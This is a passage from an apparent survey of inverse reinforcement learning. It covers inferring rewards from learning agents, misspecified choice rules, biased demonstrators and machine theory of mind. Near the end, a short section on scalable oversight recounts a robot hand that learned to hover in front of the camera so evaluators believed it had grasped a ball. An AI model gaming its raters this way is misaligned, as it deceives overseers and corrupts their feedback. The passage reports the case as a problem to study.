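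Their simulations showed the same trade-off. For two arms with average rewards of 1 and 0.5, they ran UCB 100 times at two levels of exploration and compared the squared error of the estimated gap with the regret. The results for both levels fell on one line, along which doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error. With four arms with rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the worst arm was the hardest to estimate because the learner played it least. As with settled agents, the observer is least certain about the options the agent likes least.

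Guo and colleagues also tried the method on battery charging. Earlier researchers had used a bandit algorithm to look for the charging protocol that makes a battery last longest, and Guo and colleagues asked whether they could infer battery lifetime under each protocol from the order of the tests alone. They took 20 protocols with average lifetimes between 573 and 1,208 charging cycles at high temperature, drew lifetimes from distributions fitted to real experiments and physical simulations, and ran the bandit algorithm UCB on them. The estimates improved for every protocol as the run grew longer. In a separate test with genes as the arms, the error hardly changed when the number of genes rose from 100 to 400.

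A laboratory that ran such tests would normally have the lifetimes too, so the experiment serves more to check the method than to show a practical use for it. The observer also knew the algorithm, its settings and the size of the noise, which is realistic for software with published defaults but not for people, who often randomise their choices.

### Recovering what a randomised learner believes

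In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover the reward gaps that a learner with randomized choices, as in Thompson sampling, believes in at each moment, rather than the true gaps. A gambler who loses the first five plays on a good machine avoids it out of a false belief that it is bad, so the gambler's choices at that point are evidence about that belief.

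Suppose the learner's belief about arm $a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. Thompson sampling's choice probabilities generally have no simple formula when there are more than two arms, so Petriconi and colleagues work with a family of learners that approximate it:

$$q_a=v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

Here $q_a$ is the probability of playing arm $a$, $v$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and $\kappa$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer reverses the formula to get $\mu_a-\kappa=\sigma_a v^{-1}(q_a)$, and $\kappa$ cancels when it subtracts one arm from another. The believed gap between arm $a$ and the arm the learner plays most, $b$, is

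$$\mu_b-\mu_a=\sigma_b\,v^{-1}(q_b)-\sigma_a\,v^{-1}(q_a)$$

The agent's posterior means depend on payouts the observer can't see, but its posterior standard deviations depend only on the prior, the noise and the number of plays. If the prior and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, then $\sigma_a=1/\sqrt{1+N_a}$ after $N_a$ plays of action $a$.

Suppose a learner has played one machine 24 times and another 8 times, and now picks the second with probability 20%. The standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.33. With the normal curve, $v^{-1}(0.8)=0.84$ and $v^{-1}(0.2)=-0.84$, so the learner believes in a gap of

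$$0.2\times0.84+0.33\times0.84\approx0.45$$

The result depends on the assumed rule. If the learner used exact Thompson sampling, the same 20% would mean a believed gap of 0.33.

The calculation becomes unstable once the learner strongly favours one arm. The curve $v$ is almost flat near 0 and 1, so very different beliefs produce nearly the same behaviour there. If the true probability is 20% and the observer estimates 21%, the inferred gap changes by only 0.02. If the true probability is 0.2% and the observer estimates 1.2%, with the same numbers of plays, the inferred gap falls from 1.53 to 1.20.

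For this reason, Petriconi and colleagues infer gaps only in rounds where the learner plays an arm other than its most-played one and picks each of the two arms with a probability of at least $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ makes each inference more stable but leaves fewer usable rounds. As the learner settles, usable rounds run out.

### What the observer has to know

The observer no longer needs to know the exact algorithm, but the learner must still follow the assumed formula at least approximately, and the observer must know the prior and the noise. Most importantly, the observer needs the choice probabilities, which it can't determine from a single choice.

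The paper's main solution is to watch a learner that updates its beliefs only after every batch of $n$ rounds. Within a batch the probabilities stay fixed, so the observer can count choices. With $B$ batches and $K$ arms, all its estimates are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KB/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. For four arms and 20 batches of 1,000 rounds, that is about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The guarantee on the gaps then requires a $\gamma$ above 13%.

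The main experiments used four arms with mean rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. When the learner followed the assumed formula and the observer knew the exact choice probabilities, the method recovered the gaps between the rewards the learner believed the arms had, to within rounding error. When the observer instead counted choices in batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000, larger batches gave better probability estimates but also slowed the learner down.

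Another experiment applied the method to learners outside the assumed family, again with exact probabilities and with $\gamma$ at 40%. Thompson sampling gave smaller errors than two other randomised algorithms, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. Errors from using the wrong S-shaped curve stayed bounded. If the observer's prior variance for one arm was wrong by a factor of up to four, the error was largest early and generally faded as the learner gathered data.

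The headline measure of error averages over all rounds and counts unused rounds as zero, so it falls when the learner settles even if the inferences get no better. With eight arms and $\gamma$ at 40%, hardly any rounds qualified for use and the measured error was very small. Petriconi and colleagues warn against reading this as better inference.

Guo and colleagues treat the arms as unrelated, while Petriconi and colleagues also allow the learner's prior beliefs about different arms to be correlated. In a linear bandit, each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of known features, so playing one arm also gives information about others. Guha, James and colleagues extended the inverse problem to this setting in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024).

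### Watching a learner in sequential problems

In a problem with many states, the observer can look at how the whole policy changes. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced this setting and illustrated it with Alice, who learns a game by playing against her grandfather until she can beat him. Bob watches her improve, but he can't ask about the rules because they share no language. The grandfather is no expert, so Alice stops improving early, and copying her final play would make Bob no better than she is. If Bob can work out what she was trying to achieve, he may be able to surpass her.

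The method assumes that each new policy is a softmax over the action values of the previous one. The logarithm of the new policy then gives those values, up to one constant per state, and the observer can recover a reward from them. In tests on discrete and continuous tasks, an observer trained on the recovered reward could outperform the learner it had watched.

Real learners don't improve at every step. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume only that the learner changes its policy in the direction that most increases its expected reward. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of its policy at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ the size of the step and $w$ the weights of a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Then

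$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=\alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta\mu(\theta_t)\,w$$

where $\mu(\theta_t)$ contains the feature expectations of the policy, the same discounted totals that Abbeel and Ng matched. The equation is linear in $w$, so the observer can find the weights by ordinary least squares, without solving the forward problem.

Suppose a cat chooses between a windowsill and a rug, and $\theta$ is the log-odds that it chooses the windowsill. If it does so with probability $p$, its expected reward rises with $\theta$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$ times the difference in reward. The cat starts at $p=0.5$, and one gradient step of size 0.4 raises $\theta$ from 0 to 0.1, so the windowsill must be worth $0.1/(0.4\times0.25)=1$ more than the rug. Once the cat chooses the windowsill 99% of the time, a step of the same size raises $\theta$ by only about 0.004, and an optimal learner's policy doesn't change at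 all.

The observer rarely sees $\theta$ or the step size. The method therefore fits a policy to the actions at each stage, then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the reward weights. The observer can't determine the scale of the reward without the step size, because doubling a cat's reward and halving its step size would leave its learning unchanged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also infers the reward from states and actions alone, but assumes that the observer knows the learning rate.

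In a grid with five kinds of area, Ramponi and colleagues' gradient method recovered the rewards of four learners, including some that don't follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' older method failed on one of the four and needed more learning steps on two others. On two simulated robots, the gradient method found a useful reward for both, while the older method failed on the hopping robot. The robot comparison favours the gradient method, because it had to find only the weights of a few hand-picked features, such as distance moved, while the older method had to train a neural network.

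### When a learner teaches more than a settled agent

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, compared demonstrators that learn with demonstrators that follow a fixed softmax rule. In their simplest example, button A usually gives an apple and button B a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the fruits are swapped. The observer sees each button press and the resulting fruit, and tries to infer which fruit the demonstrator prefers.

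Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, with $\beta=2$. A settled demonstrator that likes apples presses A 98% of the time if the buttons are reliable and 69% if $\epsilon$ is 0.4. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the buttons make no difference, so it presses A 50% of the time and its choices carry no information about which fruit it likes. A learner starts out knowing nothing and presses a button at random. If it gets an apple and likes apples, it values that button at 1 and the untried one at 0, so it presses the same button again 88% of the time. If it gets an apple but prefers bananas, it presses the same button again only 12% of the time. These figures don't depend on $\epsilon$. Even when the buttons are useless and the learner is wrong to credit one for the fruit, its next press still depends on which fruit it likes.

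An observer watching a learner can even distinguish rewards that potential shaping makes equivalent for a settled agent. In the earlier example of a trip from A to B, the original rewards were 0 for reaching B and 1 for leaving it, and the reshaped ones were 9 and −9. A learner whose estimates start at zero behaves differently under the two, because its first arrival at B gives a reward of 9 under the reshaped version and 0 under the original, and it discovers the reward for leaving only later. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four rewards that an observer could not tell apart by watching a settled demonstrator. After 500 trajectories from a learner with $\beta=5$, the observer was almost certain of the right reward.

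A learner sometimes reveals less about its reward than a settled demonstrator does. In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible rewards, the learner revealed more than the demonstrator when $\beta$ was 2 but less when it was 10. In small random environments, each trajectory from a learner carried less information, but the total over 200 trajectories was higher. Giles and Chan explain that a settled demonstrator keeps showing what the best course of action is, while a learner reacts to many different experiences.

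The benefit disappears if the observer treats the learner as settled. In the grid, such an observer gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 trajectories. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. For one learner, the observer still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across most settings of the rule.

All the demonstrators were simulated. Giles and Chan had people in mind, such as a listener who doesn't yet know which music they like, but the study doesn't show that real people learn in ways an observer could model well enough.

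### How people search for a maximum

Some evidence about how people explore comes from a task where the observer knows the reward and infers the search strategy. In *Inverse Bayesian Optimization*, Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues (2021) asked 28 people to look for an invisible target inside a circle on a screen. Each click gave a score, which was higher closer to the target, and each new click had to be within 0.2 inches of the last. A round lasted 3 to 10 moves, and everyone played at least 228 rounds.

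The second move reveals the most about a player's taste for exploration. The first is a guess, since the player has no idea where the target is. If it raises the score, continuing in the same direction uses what the player has learned, while turning at a right angle tests a direction the player knows nothing about. From the third move on, a player who has turned has enough information to work out the direction of the target, so later moves reveal less. The researchers changed the number of points per unit of distance in every round because players could otherwise have calculated the sideways slope from the first move.

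They modelled each player as using Bayesian optimisation, the search method that Balakrishnan and colleagues applied to reward parameters. In this model, the player has a belief about the score at each point and uses a rule, called an acquisition function, to choose the next click based on that belief. UCB is one such rule. Another picks the point most likely to improve the score, and a third picks the point with the largest expected improvement. For each player, the program calculated the probability of the observed angles under each rule, allowing for random variation around the rule's best angle.

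Many of the players explored more than any of the standard rules allowed, so none of the rules described them well. Sandholtz and colleagues added a minimum turning angle, which could differ depending on whether the first move had raised or lowered the score. This raised the total log-likelihood on held-out rounds from −2,036 to −1,709. By their count, nine players nearly always exploited what they knew, six explored regardless of what the first move had shown, two explored more after a success, and two explored more after a failure.

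Players who explored more, as measured by a larger minimum angle, gained less on the second move (a correlation of −0.81) and more on the third (0.49). A player who always turned at a right angle gained an average of 0.1 points on the second move and 13.8 on the third, while one who mostly kept going gained 9.5 and 9.6. The researchers found no significant link between the fitted strategy and the total gain over a whole round.

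These differences between people make it harder to infer an unknown reward. If an observer assumed that the player turning at right angles was already heading for the best spot, they would conclude that the target lay to the side, even when the first move had gone straight towards it. Guo and colleagues' estimators avoid this mistake because they use the learner's exact rule. Sandholtz and colleagues could estimate the rule because they had designed the reward themselves and kept it simple enough to know roughly what players believed about it. An observer who knows neither the reward nor the rule can't tell from the second move alone whether the player is exploring or already prefers that direction.

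## When the assumed choice rule is wrong

Someone walks home from work through a park every day, although the direct route is ten minutes shorter. An observer who assumes softmax choice concludes that this person likes the park. But the direct route passes a bakery, and the walker may be avoiding it for fear of going in.

Suppose a cake gives the walker a reward of 5 straight away and −9 one step later. The walker discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for the present step and the next two. At the bakery door, buying a cake is worth 5 − 9/2 = 0.5, so the walker would buy one. One step earlier, when the walker is choosing the route, the same cake is worth 5/2 − 9/3 = −0.5, so a detour that avoids the bakery is worth taking if its reward is −0.3.

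Exponential discounting rules out such a change of mind, so an observer who assumes exponential discounting can explain the detour only by assigning the park a positive reward. If the bakery closes, this observer will expect the walks in the park to continue, but the walker will switch to the direct route. More data from before the closure would make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

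### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether an observer could infer the choice rule along with the reward instead of assuming it. They call the choice rule a planner $p$, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A pair $(p,R)$ fits the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

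Any reward function fits, because some planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Three pairs that fit the walker perfectly are:

| Planner | Reward | Why the walker goes through the park |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the walker does in each state, 0 for anything else | The walker likes it |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else | The walker dislikes it and always does the most disliked thing |
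| Follows a fixed habit and ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | The walker has no preference |

These pairs predict the same action in every state, so no further observation can distinguish them. However, watching a demonstrator in several environments can sometimes reduce the ambiguity caused by potential shaping.

An assistant that tried to help the walker without knowing the planner could go badly wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function.

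### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument that this doesn't help has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits already contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it.
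2. A few extra instructions therefore turn a program for the true pair into a program for the habit pair. The new program works out the policy, then describes a planner that always returns it and a reward of zero.
3. So the habit pair is at most slightly more complex than the true one. The same goes for the other two pairs in the table.

The opposite of the true reward is just as hard to exclude. If $(p,R)$ fits the observed actions, so does the pair with reward $-R$ and a planner that flips the sign of its reward before applying $p$. If the two minus signs added three bits to the program, a prior that halves with each extra bit would make the true reward eight times as probable as its opposite, and more data would not change those odds because both pairs predict the same actions.

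A few instructions can still matter under such a prior, since it would favour the true pair over the habit by about 1,000 to 1 if the true pair were ten bits shorter. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore also argue, as a conjecture, that the true pair is much more complex than the habit. A realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour in a 1984 study, so a "reasonable" split between planner and reward probably depends on who is making it.

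### Ways around the result

The result assumes that the observer has only the agent's behaviour and a preference for simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer must add normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward or planner that can't come from observation. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Softmax choice is one such assumption, and it rules out both the planner that minimises reward and the one that follows a fixed habit.

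Few people would object to ruling out agents who always do what they like least, but weak assumptions like this still leave difficult cases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If the observer knows that people underestimate how long tasks take, it can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. If it assumes hyperbolic discounting instead, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant with that belief might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

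If an observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks, it can learn the planner from those tasks and use it to infer rewards in others. The observer can also consider only certain planners, such as those that are close to optimal or make the best use of limited time and computation. Mindermann and Armstrong think the last restriction could explain many biases in theory, but would be extremely difficult to apply.

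### How much error each choice rule tolerates

In practice, most observers assume one of the three standard choice rules and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors these rules tolerate. Suppose the demonstrator follows choice rule $g$ and the observer assumes $f$. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward $\hat R$ that explains the behaviour:

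$$f(\hat R)=g(R)$$

The question is whether $\hat R$ must then agree with the true reward $R$ on the ranking of all policies, or at least on which policies are optimal.

| Assumed rule | The ranking is right if and only if | The optimal policies are right if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice | The demonstrator follows softmax choice, with any beta | The best actions are still the likeliest in every state |
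| Maximum causal entropy | The demonstrator follows maximum causal entropy, with any beta | No simple condition is known |
| Optimal choice | Never | The demonstrator takes every optimal action and no others, so there is no error |

In symbols, the two conditions for softmax choice are

$$g(R)(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta_R\,Q^{*}(s,a)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \arg\max_a g(R)(a\mid s)=\arg\max_a Q^{*}(s,a)$$

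The positive number $\beta_R$ may differ between reward functions. The theorems also require the demonstrator to take every action with positive probability, though Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this condition.

A wrong $\beta$ changes only the scale of the inferred reward, so the ranking is still right. The earlier demonstrator, who takes the best of three actions nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random, causes a worse error. An observer who assumes softmax choice with $\beta=1$ correctly infers which action is best, and that it beats each of the others by $\ln 28\approx3.3$, but also infers that the other two are equal even if their rewards differ.

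An observer who mistakes maximum causal entropy for softmax choice can misidentify the best action. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while B gives 0.5 and leads to a state with three actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward of 0. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a demonstrator who follows maximum causal entropy values B at $0.5+0.9\ln3\approx1.49$ and takes it 62% of the time. An observer who assumes softmax over ordinary action values concludes that B is better, although A earns twice as much.

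### Small errors in the discount factor or the transitions

Every choice rule in the table also contains a discount factor and a transition model. Skalse and Abate proved that both must be exactly right to guarantee that the inferred reward has the correct optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how wrong the inferred reward can be on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities differ even slightly from the true ones, the observer can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

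For example, a loan might give the borrower a reward of 1,000 now and −1,110 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loan is worth 1,000 − 999 = 1, and a borrower who chooses by softmax with $\beta=1$ takes it 73% of the time. An observer who knows the first reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 infers a repayment of 999/0.89 ≈ 1,122. An adviser who later uses this figure with the correct discount factor values the loan at about −10 and recommends against it.

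The mistake is serious only because two large amounts nearly cancel. If the loan brought 10 now and cost 10 later, it would still be worth 1, and the same error would lower its value only to 0.9. The adviser would also have reached the right decision by using the wrong discount factor of 0.89 throughout. In the same environment, the inferred action values produce the demonstrator's choice probabilities, so the best action is also the same. The inferred reward can lead to wrong decisions when someone corrects the discount factor or uses the reward in a different environment.

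Even with the right choice rule and parameters, a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose one of two options has a reward 0.01 higher than the other, so a softmax chooser with $\beta=1$ takes it 50.25% of the time. An observer that estimates 49.75% instead will infer that the other option is better. On Skalse and Abate's scale, this is the largest possible error, because the scale ignores the size of rewards, which the observer often can't separate from $\beta$ anyway. Yet acting on the mistake would lose only 0.01 in reward per choice.

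These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate expect that nearly correct parameters will usually give similar rankings, and suggest that restricting the possible rewards could remove some bad cases. For instance, if only one transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But the observer then has to be sure the true reward is of that kind.

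### How inference does with ordinary mistakes

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They first prove a pessimistic result for continuous actions. For any set of recorded actions, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose reward is very different from the one the observer infers. Their proof gives the demonstrator's policy narrow spikes at the recorded actions. A spike can make an action the most likely one and still contain hardly any probability. They point out that real biases are unlikely to match the recorded actions in this way.

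They then give a condition that rules out such spikes. It requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards as the reward parameters $\theta$ move away from their best-fitting values, with a curvature of at least $c$. Roughly, raising the reward of chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. For a true policy $\pi^*$ and an assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, the error in the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ then satisfies

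$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|^2\;\leq\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average log ratio between the true and assumed probabilities of the demonstrator's actions. With $c=1$ and a divergence of 0.01, the typical error in the parameters is at most about 0.14. Because the bound is on the squared error, the divergence has to fall by a factor of four to halve the maximum typical error.

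Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes. For five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 9. That is too loose to be reassuring, since the divergence between a 73% preference and a coin toss is only 0.11.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more informative. In small grids, demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction, or cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the size of the bias. The researchers then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed choice rule moved from near-optimal play towards a model trained on these recordings, the observer's estimate of the pad's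 location steadily improved.

Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, either the value of a goal or the position of the pad. This rules out potential shaping, so the results don't contradict the worst-case theorems. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward and use a measure of error that can be misleading. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close by this measure but rank the options in opposite orders.

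### When a bias helps the observer

Systematic biases harmed reward inference much more in the experiments in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021). The demonstrators were simulated, because nobody knows a real person's reward well enough to check the inference. They had biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated belief in their control over events. The observer had to identify the correct reward function from 64 candidates, in 20 random environments with 10 states each.

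An observer that treated biased demonstrators as softmax choosers could end up assigning the true reward a lower probability than it started with, so it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. For example, one short-sighted demonstrator went to a nearby reward because a larger one was too far away for it to consider. The observer concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much larger.

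The observer often did far better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also helped, for example a low discount factor when the demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead.

When the observer knew the bias exactly, many biased demonstrators revealed more about their reward than a rational one did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. The observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44% for five steps and 25% for seven, which is no better than guessing. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward, while those who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to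 speed.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias precisely. In the walker's case, knowing that people sometimes take detours to avoid temptation would be enough, because the observer could then check whether the detours stop when the bakery is shut.

### Options the demonstrator did not have

Even if an agent follows the softmax rule exactly, an observer can infer the wrong reward by being wrong about the options the agent was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. An observer who thinks the shopper compared both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

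The inference can come out backwards. Suppose someone new to a city knows only two routes home, which take 40 and 45 minutes, and takes the shorter one. The observer wants to know whether each extra minute has a reward of 0.1 or −0.1, and assumes softmax choice with $\beta=1$:

| Routes the observer thinks the person knew (minutes) | Evidence from one trip |
|---|---|
| 40, 45 (correct) | 1.6 to 1 that the person dislikes walking |
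| 10, 20, 40, 45 | 10 to 1 that the person likes walking |
| 10, 20, 40 | 24 to 1 that the person likes walking |

The last case is the worst because the observer thinks the person chose the longest route available.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grids containing lava, which the demonstrator wanted to avoid. They measured how much reward a robot lost by being wrong about which options the demonstrator had. When the demonstrator lacked the best option but the robot's assumed set included every option the demonstrator did have, the average loss was 0.23. When the assumed set also left out some of the demonstrator's real options, the average rose to 2.06 and the largest loss was 24.7. The typical loss was still zero, because most errors didn't change the robot's behaviour.

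Some errors cancel on average. The expected loss is zero if the demonstrator would make the same choice from the actual set of options as from the set the observer assumes, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers err on the side of assuming too many options. This reduces the risk of the worst case but can still lead to the wrong conclusion, as the second row of the table shows.

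### Information the observer did not have

The demonstrator may also have known something that the data set leaves out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data set doesn't include blood pressure, the patients look identical and the doctors seem to choose B 75% of the time. An observer who assumes softmax choice with $\beta=1$ infers that B's reward is higher than A's by $\ln 3\approx1.10$ for every patient. A program trained to maximize this reward would give B to all of them, including the quarter who need A.

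Benac and colleagues look for the smallest amount of missing information that would make the doctors' choices nearly optimal. They give each patient's record $n$ a list of adjustments to the reward, $z_n$, and solve

$$\min_{z,\theta}\sum_n\|z_n\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{n,t}\big\|a_{nt}-\pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\big\|\leq\zeta$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is what the data set records about patient $n$ at time $t$, $a_{nt}$ is the treatment, and $\pi^*_{r_\theta}$ is the best policy for the adjusted reward. The threshold $\zeta$ sets how closely the policy has to match the doctors' choices. In practice, the method first fits one reward to all patients as usual, then freezes it and adds adjustments only where needed to explain the remaining choices. In the example, each patient who received A needs an adjustment of more than 1.10 in favour of A, and the others need none.

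The paper tests the method on navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and intensive care records. It reports that the adjustments grew in proportion to the amount of missing information, and that hiding unimportant features had little effect. The method doesn't recover the missing information. It also assumes the doctors act nearly optimally, so it would count their mistakes as missing information.

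### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the choice rule instead of assuming one. They trained a neural network planner that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They then held the trained planner fixed and adjusted the reward until the planner's output matched the demonstrator's behaviour.

An observer who doesn't know how an agent plans can't infer its reward from behaviour alone, so "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" tested two extra assumptions. In one version, the observer knew the reward in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, used those to learn a model of how the agent plans, and then inferred the reward in the rest. In the other, the observer knew no rewards. It first trained the planning model to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the model and the inferred rewards together to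 fit the demonstrator's actions. Both versions assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in every task.

The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalised squares. There were 12 simulated demonstrators, including a "sophisticated" one that, like the walker, took a longer path around a temptation. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward:

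| Observer's planner | Average over all demonstrators | Sophisticated | Sophisticated with softmax noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.5% | 51.5% |
| Network trained on softmax choice | 79.7% | 77.1% | 74.5% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Planner and rewards learned together | 86.4% | 87.9% | 77.0% |
| The same, without starting near optimal | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
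| Exact calculation, no learned planner | 71.9% | 96.7% | 48.0% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming optimal or softmax choice. But the network only approximates planning, and for demonstrators without softmax noise, the approximation error outweighed the benefit of learning. For all six of these demonstrators, an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal choice gave better rewards than either learned planner, even though five of them had a bias. The exact calculation failed badly on most of the noisy demonstrators.

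The fifth row shows the impossibility result in practice. The version without a near-optimal starting point inferred almost useless rewards, yet it was the best at predicting what the sophisticated demonstrator would do in grids with new walls. It got 71% of actions right, compared with 62% for the version that started near optimal, so an observer who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen it.

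### Observers trained on many agents

Another approach is to train one observer on a large population of agents, so that it learns what agents are generally like and needs to observe only a little of each new agent's behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built such an observer, ToMnet, from three neural networks. The first summarises an agent's past behaviour as a short list of numbers, the second summarises its actions so far in the current episode, and the third uses both summaries to predict its next action.

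In the simplest test, each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained separate versions of their observer network, ToMnet, on populations of 1,000 agents. In one population nearly every agent strongly favoured one action, and in another the agents were much more random. After seeing a single action, the ideal prediction is that an agent from the first population has a 96% chance of repeating it, compared with 25% for an agent from the second. ToMnet learned to make nearly ideal predictions without being given the formula. A network trained on one population made worse predictions about the other, but one trained on a mixture learned to infer which kind of agent it was observing.

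ToMnet could also infer the goals of agents that plan, and predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs about where things are. This would help with the walker or the peanut shopper, whose behaviour makes sense only if you know what they expect or have noticed. But a network can predict behaviour without separating the agent's planner from its reward, so good predictions don't show that it has inferred the reward. Researchers can train the network to identify the goals of artificial agents because they chose those goals and can use them as labels. They have no such labels for people, and what the network learns from artificial agents may not apply to humans.

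*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that ToMnet+, a later version of ToMnet, inferred an agent's social network from its past movements and predicted with over 80% accuracy where the agent wanted to go.

### Modelling what an evaluator believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies a similar idea to people who rate an AI system's behaviour. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball gave it good ratings. A program that treats these ratings as accurate learns to reward hovering.

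Lang and Forré assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. If $\epsilon_k(o)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes feature $k$ is present after watching video $o$, and $R_k$ is how much they value it, the rating is

$$G(o)=\sum_k\epsilon_k(o)\,R_k$$

Suppose the evaluator gives the hovering hand a rating of 1 and is certain that the hand has grasped the ball. An observer who knows this belief infers that grasping is worth 1 and learns nothing about the value of hovering. To find the value of every feature, the observer needs videos that produce enough different beliefs in the evaluator. If every hand that seems to grasp the ball also seems to move quickly, the observer can learn only the combined value of grasping and speed.

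Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model can be enough. It must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the evaluator's true beliefs allow, and still leave no ambiguity about the value of what actually happened. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained AI model, but have not yet tested this on real evaluators.

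## Choosing what to observe

An observer who has only a fixed log of the demonstrator's actions must assume more about the demonstrator to rule out more reward functions. If the observer can also change the demonstrator's surroundings, ask questions or get the demonstrator's help, the new evidence can rule out some of them without those assumptions.

### The same reward in a second environment

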